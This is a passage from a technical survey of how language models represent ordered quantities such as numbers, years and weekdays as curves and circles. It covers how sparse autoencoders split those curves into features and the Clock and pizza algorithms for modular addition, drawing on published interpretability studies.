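The two theories also conflict over very small steps. If similarity falls exponentially, the squared distance between neighbours is proportional to d instead of d², and the measured length of the curve keeps growing as the steps get finer. This matters less in practice because the leading components are smooth waves. However, Modell and colleagues had to reduce text embeddings to a few components before distances along the curves made sense.

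They also suggest why a model might benefit from representing numbers on a curve. If numbers lie on a straight line, the weighted sums that the next layer computes can only give the number, rescaled or shifted. If they lie on a curve that also has coordinates for the number's square and cube, the next layer can compute any cubic function of the number in one step. On this view, training produces the curve because later layers need it.

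### The horseshoe effect

Arches also appear in data where nothing uses them for computation. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) studied how 401 members of the US House of Representatives voted on 669 roll calls in 2005. It used multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that draws a map from a table of distances, and measured the distance between two members by how often they disagreed. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA on the votes gave a similar picture.

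Their explanation needs only an order. Place the members of one party on a line from 0 to 1, and let each bill divide the line at a random point, with those on one side voting yes and those on the other voting no. Two members then disagree in proportion to the distance between them. The researchers converted these distances so that large ones counted for less, since only small distances are reliable. The first two components at position x were then approximately

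$$\sin\big(3.67\,(x-\tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(6.39\,(x-\tfrac12)\big).$$

These form a horseshoe when plotted against each other. The first component reverses direction at about x = 0.93, so the most extreme members are not quite at the tips, as with A and G in the example above.

This uses the same mathematics as the theory of the years. Both start from a similarity that decays exponentially with distance along a line, and for the same rate of decay, the formulas of Karkada and colleagues give the same two frequencies. Ecologists and archaeologists have known about the effect for decades, and psychologists call it the Guttman effect.

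PCA can produce waves even from a path made of random steps. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that the principal components of such a path, called Brownian motion, trace Lissajous curves. A turning point in such a plot may therefore mean nothing, and the paper relies on one only because a separate measure of the network's errors changes in the same way. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) calls these waves "phantom oscillations" and reports that each component typically has its own frequency and that the slower waves explain more variance. The co-occurrence theory predicts the same two signs for calendar words and years.

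PCA would show a curve like the arch of years in GPT-2 small or the horseshoe of numbers in ALBERT for almost any set of words whose similarity fades smoothly with distance in the order. These curves are evidence that the model represents nearby values similarly, but not that the curve formed for a purpose. A closed circle is evidence of slightly more, because a sequence with two ends gives a horseshoe with a gap. For the days of the week to form a circle, Sunday must resemble Monday about as much as Monday resembles Tuesday, but this is also only evidence about similarity.

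### Predictions that would separate the accounts

Circles can arise because a task needs them. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. Each pair of numbers occurred only once in the data, so no two numbers were correlated, but the network's embeddings still contained circles. Accuracy was 94% when the researchers kept only the directions that encoded the relevant sines and cosines, and fell to 3% when they removed only those directions. They call such features value-coding, because the network stores a quantity to calculate with, and contrast them with presence-coding features, which only record that something is there.

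This gives a clear test when the inputs are uncorrelated, but calendar words in ordinary text are both correlated and useful for calculation, so testing them requires other predictions.

Smooth similarity makes the slowest wave the largest. A circle built for addition modulo 113 could instead have any frequency from 1 to 56, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant turns one frequency into another, which makes them equally suitable. *From Neurons to Neutrons* uses a similar argument for a network trained on the properties of atomic nuclei. The network's embeddings separate even from odd numbers of protons, a fast alternation that smoothness alone would not produce. Smoothness also can't fully explain the short periods in number representations, although tokenizers complicate that case, as does the fact that some numbers appear more often than others.

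The shape can also be tested more strictly. A cycle should give two leading components of equal size, as the weekdays did (1.43 and 1.43), while a line should give unequal ones, as the letters did (1.63 and 0.93). *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* offers a general method for comparing candidate shapes, such as circles, lines and clusters, instead of judging a plot by eye. The method found all three in expressions of time. It identifies the shape that fits best but does not explain why that shape arises.

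For weekdays and months, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* found that distances along the loop of activations correlate strongly with distances along a second loop formed by the model's output probabilities. The correlation would be expected if the model used the first loop to choose its answer, but text statistics could also shape both loops independently. Only an intervention can decide between these explanations.

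The most direct experiment would be to train a language model on altered text. Replacing every weekday with a random one would remove the correlations, and adding all 49 sums such as "two days after Monday is Wednesday" equally often would make calculation useful without making any pair of days more frequent than another. The circle should disappear if similarity is its only cause, but should still form if the model builds circles for arithmetic, as one did for addition modulo 113. Fu and colleagues' experiments with shuffled numbers suggest that this is feasible for small models.

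## How a sparse autoencoder divides a curve among features

An SAE feature can only add a multiple of one fixed direction, so the SAE has to divide a circle or any other curve among several features. How it divides the curve determines what each feature appears to mean and whether someone reading the features one at a time would notice the curve.

### Covering a circle

Suppose that the values of a concept can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and that an SAE has n directions spaced evenly around it. If only one feature can be active at a time, the best approximation to a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction is that direction with strength cos φ. This leaves an error of length sin φ. The error is largest halfway between two directions, where it is

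$$\sin\frac{\pi}{n}.$$

With seven directions, the worst-case error is 0.43, almost half the radius. It falls below 0.05 only with 63 directions or more.

If two features can be active together, three directions are enough to rebuild every point on the circle exactly. Directions 120 degrees apart divide the circle into three arcs, and any point on an arc is a weighted sum of the two directions at its ends. Two directions are not enough, because the ReLU prevents negative strengths. The constant vector b_d could shift the circle into the region that two directions can reach, but both features would then have to be active on every text without a weekday to cancel the shift.

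The sparsity penalty determines which arrangement has the lower loss. When two features are active and reconstruct the point exactly, the L1 penalty depends on the sum of their strengths, which averages (n/π) tan(π/n) around the circle.

| Directions | Worst error, one active | Average sum of strengths, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 1.01 |
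| 63 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Extra directions lower the L1 penalty even when three already give a perfect reconstruction, because the two active directions are then closer to the target and less of their strength cancels out. Most of the reduction comes from the first few added directions. Going from 3 directions to 7 cuts the penalty by 35%, and going from 7 to 63 cuts it by another 7%.

Some SAEs penalise the number of active features instead of their strengths. If each active feature adds 0.01 to the loss, in the same units as the squared error, then using one feature gives a lower loss than using two once there are at least 19 directions. This is because the average squared error with one feature, about π²/(3n²) for n directions, is then below 0.01. In a TopK SAE, a second weekday feature would take a place that could go to a feature for another concept. All three designs therefore favour many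 narrow features, provided the dictionary has room for them.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on artificial data consisting of points from a circle. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, each feature covered a shorter arc. The total loss fell slightly with each increase and levelled off only after dozens of features.

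Varying the intensity largely stopped the tiling. When the points lay at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two features for each dimension the shape spans, or four for a circle. Michaud and colleagues think the SAE then learns one feature for each end of each axis. Those four features reconstruct the circle's points exactly at any distance from the centre, because their strengths are the positive parts of x, −x, y and −y.

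A narrow feature, by contrast, needs a threshold to keep it at zero outside its arc. If the threshold is fixed, the feature covers a wide arc on strong inputs and a narrow one, or none, on weak inputs. A TopK SAE should not have this problem, because it ranks the features against one another, and the ranking can stay the same when the input's strength changes. Michaud and colleagues did not test a TopK SAE.

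The calculation also assumes that a concept can take any value on the circle. The weekdays take only seven values, and seven features, one for each day, reconstruct them exactly. *Spokes, not a Ring* offers evidence that the weekdays are seven discrete states. If so, one feature per day would be an accurate description rather than a fragmented one.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) accepts that the model represents the days in a circular order. It disputes only that the parts of the curve between the days have their own meaning.

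### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give names to these arrangements. An SAE captures a shape if one small group of features S rebuilds all of it:

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every point } x \text{ on the shape.}$$

The group may contain at most k features, where k is the number of dimensions of the flat space around the shape (2 for a circle, 3 for a helix). The same features are active everywhere on the shape, and only their proportions change.

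Any larger group of features tiles the shape in one of two ways. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch with almost no overlap. In dilution, several features are active at every point and the set changes gradually along the shape, so every stretch has redundant features.

To tell these apart, Bhalla and colleagues use a statistical model of which features are active together. From it, they score each pair of features +1 if the two tend to be active together and −1 if they exclude each other, then average the scores. An average near +1 in a group of about k features indicates capture. In a much larger group, an average near −1 indicates shattering, and anything in between indicates dilution.

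Their subspace-recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture is possible. The shape has to lie in a flat k-dimensional space, and the dictionary has to contain k features whose directions span exactly that space. The absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary has to stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is one third for a circle. If the SAE also rebuilds the shape with a small error, an idealised decoder that uses the same dictionary captures the shape with an error of the same order.

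The theorem assumes that the right features already exist, so it does not predict that training will find them. The idealised decoder picks features one after another and can give them negative strengths. A real encoder computes all the strengths in one step, and the ReLU keeps them at zero or above, which is why the circle needed three directions instead of two. The theorem also does not cover a dictionary that already tiles the circle, since neighbours among seven evenly spaced directions have a similarity of 0.62.

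Bhalla and colleagues then tested SAEs on shapes they had built. They made six versions of each of eight types (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments) and placed all 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million such sums, with K between 3 and 25. To measure how well the features captured a shape, they chose the k features whose directions best fitted it, kept only those features' strengths, and calculated how much of the shape's variance the result explained.

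Capture was best when K, the number of active features, was near 4. When K was lower, unrelated shapes shared the same features, and when it was much higher, several redundant features were active at each point, a problem called dilution.

The best value, K = 4, is surprisingly low. It allows only one active feature per shape, but the eight types need 2.6 dimensions on average, so four shapes together need about ten. In a separate analysis of which features depended on one another, the groups were clearest and matched the true shapes when K was between about 8 and 16, a range that fits the definition of capture better.

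### Five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues found a less tidy result in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five types of SAE on its layer 19, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features. The types were L1, TopK, JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each feature), BatchTopK (which limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The concepts they studied included weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours.

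None of the designs achieved compact capture. When the researchers added features one at a time, the explained variance levelled off only well after the features outnumbered the dimensions. They therefore classify current SAEs as diluted. The published curve averages over concepts and SAE types, so it could hide a concept that one design captures well.

The ten most important features of each SAE were plotted against the year. Most of the SAEs had some features that were active every ten years, on years with the same last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. Together the two kinds identify a year, much as the short and long Fourier periods identify a number.

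The ten-year features may have a simpler origin, though. Llama 3.1 8B has no single token for a four-digit number, so a year takes at least two, such as "193" and "5". The activations came from the last token of the prompt, so a feature active on 1915, 1925 and 1935 could be a token-level feature for "5" that would be active on that digit in any number. Bhalla and colleagues do not report testing numbers other than years.

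For the weekdays, they sampled points in the three-dimensional space around the circle and recorded which feature responded most strongly to each point. Each day had its own region. The regions of the TopK SAEs met at boundaries that depended on angle, while those of the L1 SAEs had straight boundaries, so the exact division depends partly on the SAE's design.

Bhalla and colleagues also matched features across SAEs by direction and found weak agreement. But for any one concept, the features of each SAE taken together gave similar coordinates along the shape. Tiling predicts this for a continuous circle, where an SAE could rotate all its directions by the same angle without changing the loss, so two SAEs can represent the same circle with different features.

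Giving each feature several dimensions reduces this splitting but does not eliminate it. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested this design on artificial shapes and found that it still split some of them, almost always into two parts.

### How the calendar splits in GPT-2 small

A larger dictionary gives an SAE more features to spread along a curve, so a larger SAE should have more features for the same concept. The study of calendar features in GPT-2 small mentioned earlier compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. The smallest had one weekday feature, which was strongly active on all seven days. The largest had ten, of which seven were each active on one day and three were active on every day.

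This is feature splitting. When the researchers ran PCA on the single-day features, the one from the smallest SAE lay near the mean of all the weekday features. With only one feature available, that SAE had stored what the days have in common, and the additional features in larger SAEs stored the differences. Features for the same day pointed in similar directions across SAEs of different sizes. This fits seven separate points better than a continuous circle, which features could divide starting at any point, although the researchers had selected these features because each was active on one day. The months split in the same way.

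The label given to the weekday features depends on which of the ten are grouped together. If a pair of features scores +1 when some token activates both and −1 otherwise, the seven single-day features alone average −1, which is shattering. Adding the three general features gives 45 pairs, of which 24 score +1 and 21 score −1. The average rises to 0.07, so the same seven features now belong to a diluted group. The general features also show that the single-day features had not fully absorbed the weekday direction, unlike the feature for "short", which had absorbed "starts with S".

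The SAEs learned a feature for each weekday in GPT-2 small, even though the weekday activations vary in intensity, which should have prevented this according to Michaud and colleagues' result. Unlike the artificial circle, however, real weekdays are separate points, and they probably also differ from one another in directions outside the plane of the circle, which would make it easier for a feature to isolate one day.

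The years split much less evenly. Only the largest SAEs had more than a few features for single years, mostly recent ones. Most of the other year features covered ranges of different lengths, and some were active at the start or end of each decade. Recent years probably occur more often in the training text, so errors on them add more to the SAE's training loss. Modell and colleagues also found that recent years are further apart along GPT-2 small's curve, which would make them harder to cover with one feature.

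In the PCA plot that included the features for ranges, more specific features tended to be further from the centre. Features for single recent years were furthest out, features for groups of years were in between, and features with no direct connection to dates were nearest the centre.

The angle gave the rough timeline described earlier, which orders people and events as well as years. "Knight" falls considerably before "medieval" on this timeline, and the researchers suggest the order may partly reflect when people used a word most, not only the period it refers to.

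No single feature in the SAE and no principal component of the whole dictionary corresponds to this timeline. The researchers found it only after selecting the year features. The same method gave nothing interpretable for the vast majority of other groups, so the years may be an unusually favourable case.

Splitting alone is not evidence of a curve. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that features that are either present or absent can also split into many smaller ones, with no clear interpretation. In the calendar study, the better evidence for a curve is that the smaller features have an order.

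### Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitudes

Sparse autoencoders do not split every ordered property into ordered features. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* compared four kinds of property in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B: the nesting depth of brackets (0 to 10), the indentation of Python code (0 to 5), the row and column in a table, and the magnitude of a number.

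PCA on the average activation for each value gave shapes that differed between quantities. For bracket depth and table columns, the first component explained more than 90% of the variance in the middle and later layers. Indentation needed two or three components to reach that level, and table rows needed one to four. Magnitude needed four or five, and its values showed no clear order.

For the two Gemma models, the researchers also examined Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features. They took the 20 features whose average strength varied most with the value of the property. They called a feature selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if it rose or fell more or less steadily. The table gives the counts out of 20 at the layer where the largest number of features were selective.

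| Property | Selective, 2B | Monotonic, 2B | Selective, 9B | Monotonic, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Bracket depth gave the clearest tiling. In layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active only outside all brackets, another grew steadily more active with depth, and a third peaked at the greatest depth. For magnitude, no feature in the layers examined was monotonic, and the selective ones followed no orderly pattern.

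The counts are hard to compare between properties because the selectivity test is easier to pass when a property has more values. A feature that is equally strong on a few values and zero on the rest can pass if it is active on up to three of the 11 bracket depths, but on only one of the six indentation levels. Bracket depth would therefore have more selective features than indentation even if the SAE tiled both equally well.

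The result for brackets has other weaknesses. Linear probes for depth were right at least 99% of the time on their training data but only 53–57% of the time on new data, compared with 9% for guessing. The researchers suspect that the probes relied on particular bracket characters that were common at certain depths. In the synthetic half of the data, every bracket was also wrongly closed with ")", whatever the opening bracket was. In layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 pointed in almost the same direction and only depth 0 was clearly separate, so much of the apparent order may be a contrast between being inside and outside brackets.

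The magnitude labels were coarse. Each was the number's base-10 logarithm rounded down, so every number from 100 to 999 had the same label. A feature for the last digit, or for one particular number, would look erratic on this scale even if its meaning were clear. The failure therefore shows only that the SAEs did not separate numbers by digit count in an orderly way, and is not evidence against Fourier features.

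It also does not show that the models lack a direction for magnitude, because a weighted sum of selective features can rise steadily with magnitude even if no single feature does. The magnitude probes worked to some extent, explaining 54% of the variance on new data in Gemma 2 2B and 69% in Qwen3-4B. They explained more than 93% on the training data, so they had overfitted too.

One proposed explanation for clean one-dimensional shapes is that the model can read the property directly from the token. This seems doubtful for bracket depth, because "(" is the same token at every depth, so the model has to use the preceding text to determine how many brackets are open.

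The study also measured how much each attention head rearranged the distances between the average activations. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest heads for indentation rearranged these distances far more than any head in the Gemma models, but kept the indentation levels in order. Its heads for magnitude did not keep the magnitudes in order. Nobody had published SAEs for Qwen3-4B, so the study could not check whether stronger rearrangement goes with cleaner tiling.

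In a final test, the researchers replaced the values along the three main directions with those from a token with a different label. For brackets in Gemma 2 2B, this reduced the probe's accuracy from 50% to 15%, while changing three random directions had almost no effect. The main directions therefore hold the information the probe uses. The researchers did not measure whether the models' own predictions changed.

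### What curves do to larger dictionaries

A feature that covers part of a curve cannot be used for another concept. Michaud and colleagues worked out when this would become a serious problem. They assumed that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a concept with n features falls as n^−β. The SAE then distributes N features to minimize the total loss.

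If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

because the SAE keeps adding features to common curves and neglects rarer concepts. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, a single curve was enough to cause this. The most common concept was a curve and all the others were single directions, and 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

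A circle is unlikely to keep taking up new features, because the saving from additional directions shrinks as 1/n² (β = 2). The risk is greater for shapes with more dimensions. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres with six to eight dimensions, but only when every point was the same distance from the centre. When that distance varied, these shapes also stopped taking up new features early. They consider this the strongest argument that real SAEs avoid the problem.

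They could not determine α. The frequencies of Gemma Scope features fell with slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and the problem would not arise. Tiling and absorption also change the frequencies of SAE features, which may therefore differ from those of the underlying concepts.

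A more direct sign of heavy tiling would be many features with almost the same direction. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined closely, each of these neighbours was dead, meaning that it was never active in over 250 million tokens. Many of the features still active in these pairs responded to single digits or single letters. They speculate that the SAE had begun to tile a curve of digits or letters during training, and that the sparsity penalty then eliminated one feature from each pair. They did not test this.

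Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, asked instead how the shape of a layer's activations affects the reconstruction error. They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and described the error for a dictionary of n features as

$$L(n) = A\,n^{-r} + B.$$

The rate r measures how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and B is the error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, which is too few to estimate B, so the researchers set B to zero for those layers.

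The rate was lower in layers where the activations were more curved. In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone predicted 87% of the variation in r when the researchers held out one layer at a time. They also held out whole blocks of neighbouring layers, because curvature changes with depth. Curvature and dimension together still predicted 83% of the variation in one model and 96% in the other, better than any formula based on depth alone.

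To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions and different amounts of curvature. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in the rate, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained with the largest dictionary, explaining 51% of the variation, compared with 23% for dimension. The SAEs rebuilt completely flat surfaces almost perfectly.

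The number of features an SAE needs to tile a shape should rise steeply with the shape's dimension. Halving the distance between neighbouring tiles takes twice as many features on a curve, but about a thousand times as many on a ten-dimensional surface. The curves for weekdays, months and years are therefore among the easier shapes to cover.

The evidence for a permanent floor is weaker. Zaher and colleagues could estimate B at only six layers, three in each model. In both models, the size of B followed the order expected from the layers' curvature and dimension, but three layers would fall into that order by chance one time in six. Their measurements also cover all the activations in a layer together, so they do not show how much of the error comes from numbers or calendar words.

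## What models compute with these shapes

A language model that represents weekdays on a circle may add four days to Friday by moving along that circle, or it may use the circle only to record which day the text mentions and do the adding in some other form. Small networks trained only on modular addition do add on circles. The most detailed study of a language model found that it answers questions about months differently.

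### The Clock algorithm

Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hours start again after twelve. This is called modular addition. Hours are added modulo 12 and weekdays modulo 7. If Monday is 1, Friday is 5, and four days after Friday is 5 + 4 = 9. Subtracting 7 leaves 2, which is Tuesday.

On a circle, each day is a turn of 51.4 degrees. Friday is at 257.1 degrees, and adding four days turns it another 205.7 degrees. The total is 462.9 degrees, a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is Tuesday's position.

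A network that stores each number as the cosine and sine of an angle can add two angles x and y with the identities

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y,$$

$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y.$$

For Friday plus four days, these give

$$(-0.22)(-0.90) - (-0.97)(-0.43) = -0.22,$$

$$(-0.97)(-0.90) + (-0.22)(-0.43) = 0.97,$$

which are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees. The network then scores every candidate answer c with

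$$\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \omega = \frac{2\pi}{7}.$$

Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other four days score below zero. Each score is a weighted sum of the cosine and sine the network has already computed, so this last step is easy.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer. They trained it on 30% of all sums modulo 113, and it eventually learned to solve nearly all the others. It used five circles, on which adding 1 moves a number 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of the way round. A single circle would separate the answers poorly. For example, on the 14/113 circle, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but its average score over all five circles is only 0.28.

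Scores of this form explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved performance.

### The pizza variant

The identities multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a weighted sum cannot do. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the attention and MLP steps did the multiplication. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the Clock algorithm its name in *The Clock and the Pizza*. To find out what happens when attention cannot help with the multiplication, they trained networks to add modulo 59, including one whose attention was the same for every input.

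This network took the midpoint of the two numbers' positions on the circle:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

In the weekday example, the midpoint lies at 231.4 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 462.9 degrees, which is Tuesday again. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The areas around these lines look like slices of pizza, so the network only has to find the right pair of opposite slices. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units can compute easily, instead of multiplication.

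The method fails when two numbers lie opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. More generally, the right answer's score shrinks as the two numbers move apart, because the pizza formula contains an extra factor:

$$\Big|\cos\frac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big|\ \cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big).$$

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to distinguish the two algorithms. When they kept only one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network solved 33% of sums with that circle and 91% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. The Clock formula was a better fit for a standard transformer. Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention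 could switch it between the two algorithms.

Both networks had circular embeddings, so finding a circle is not enough to identify the algorithm that uses it. The task alone does not determine the number of frequencies either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer transformers learn far fewer frequencies than one-layer MLPs on the same modular addition task.

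A network can also arrange numbers on a circle in an unfamiliar order, so the circle can go unnoticed. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learned modular multiplication. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 2 (which is 3²) by 6 (which is 3³), the network can add the exponents and get 3⁵, or 5. If the numbers go round the circle in the order of these powers, multiplication becomes a rotation. Earlier analyses had used the usual order and found a confusing mixture of all frequencies.

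### Clocks and heuristics in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add ordinary numbers with a form of the Clock. Their account is most detailed for GPT-J. In it, the model first represents the two numbers on the helix described earlier, and a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the final token. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs of layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

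The main evidence comes from patching activations at the final token. At some layers, patching in a helix for the sum, built from nine functions, restored the right answer better than patching in 27 principal components. Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them.

The Clock and pizza algorithms both produce the cosine and sine of a + b, so a helix for the sum does not prove that GPT-J uses the Clock's multiplication. The patching test is better evidence that GPT-J adds with Fourier features than that it multiplies as the Clock does.

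In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that the models don't use a single algorithm for arithmetic. They first isolated the parts of each model that matter for arithmetic. These parts alone preserved an average of 96% of the model's performance across the four basic operations. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

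Each of these neurons seemed to follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =", it slightly raises the logit of the right answer, 158. Other neurons with unrelated rules raise it further, until 158 has the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when more than 60% of the inputs overlapped.

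The Clock and bag-of-heuristics accounts overlap, because the same neuron could fit both. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 4 follows a heuristic, but it could also be one part of a Fourier feature with period 10. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 could be responding to one stretch of a slow wave. The accounts differ in that the Clock account has neurons with the same period jointly produce an angle, while a bag of heuristics needs no such groups.

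### Swapping one day for another

Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their calendar circles. They gave the models prompts of the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of a starting day and an offset of one to seven days. The prompts for months used offsets of one to twelve months.

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
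|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 small has the circles but can't do the task. Even the two larger models did no better than chance on explicit modular sums such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)". Whatever method they use for weekdays, they apparently can't apply it when the same problem is written in numbers.

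To find the circle, Engels and colleagues took the activations at the day's token and reduced them to five principal components with a matrix W. They then fitted a linear probe P that maps day α to

$$\text{circle}(\alpha) = \Big(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\Big).$$

For each prompt, they moved the activation to the ideal position of a different day, α′, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, x̄:

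$$x^* = \bar{x} + W^{T}P^{+}\big(\text{circle}(\alpha') - PW\bar{x}\big),$$

where P⁺ reverses the probe. The averaging removes any other record of the original day from that activation. If the model then gives the answer for day α′, the two coordinates must contain enough information to identify the day.

They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The effect disappeared after about layer 17, because by then the models had copied the day to the final token.

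The circle that the SAE had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B also worked. Engels and colleagues measured success by subtracting the new answer's logit from the original answer's, so lower values are better. In layer 8, the SAE's plane scored −2.01 and the fitted probe −2.58. When they used both from layer 8 in layer 6, the SAE's plane scored −2.32, but the probe scored 0.03 and had lost its effect. The SAE's plane, which it learned without labels, was therefore more robust than the probe.

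These experiments show that later layers can read the starting day from the circle. But the experiments change only the starting day, before the model does the addition, so they don't show whether it adds by rotating the circle or by using the circle as a set of seven labels and looking up the answer.

### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues studied the calculation further in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about months, weekdays and hours as well as ordinary sums. When the number to add was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. Most errors were on questions where the answer passes the end of the cycle, such as two months after December.

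To answer a question such as "What month is six months after August?", the model could add the angles on the circle of months, or it could work out 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. The table shows what each method would require.

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for August (8) | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 180° | 240° | 60° | February |
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | an even number |
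| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | remainder 4 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | last digit 4 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | remainder 14 |

If the model adds with a period of 12, the total is already the answer. With the other periods it gets the number 14, which it still has to convert to a month.

#### Locating the addition

Feucht and colleagues began with distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions hold a chosen piece of information. It trains a small set of perpendicular directions, R, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The part of an activation h₀ that lies in those directions is replaced by the corresponding part of h₁, from another prompt:

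$$h = h_0 + R\,(R^{T}h_1 - R^{T}h_0).$$

The training favours directions for which this swap produces the expected answer. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the second prompt's answer from June to December.

Swapping the starting month or the number to add at the final token, just before the MLP of layer 18, gave the expected answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer worked almost perfectly. The model therefore seems to combine the two inputs in this MLP. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

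A circular probe found the starting month or day at its own token throughout the model. At the final token, it couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

#### Moving sums between tasks

Directions trained to produce an answer may work for reasons unrelated to the model's usual method. Swapping activations between tasks is a stricter test. Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into prompts about months, and the model converted it to February. On the months task, these swaps were about as accurate as the model's normal answers, and they worked at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks.

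In the other direction, moving the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14. Questions whose answer was March could give either 3 or 15, depending on what the month's number and the number of months added came to. If the model had rotated the circle of months, these questions would have ended at the same point, with nothing to distinguish 3 from 15.

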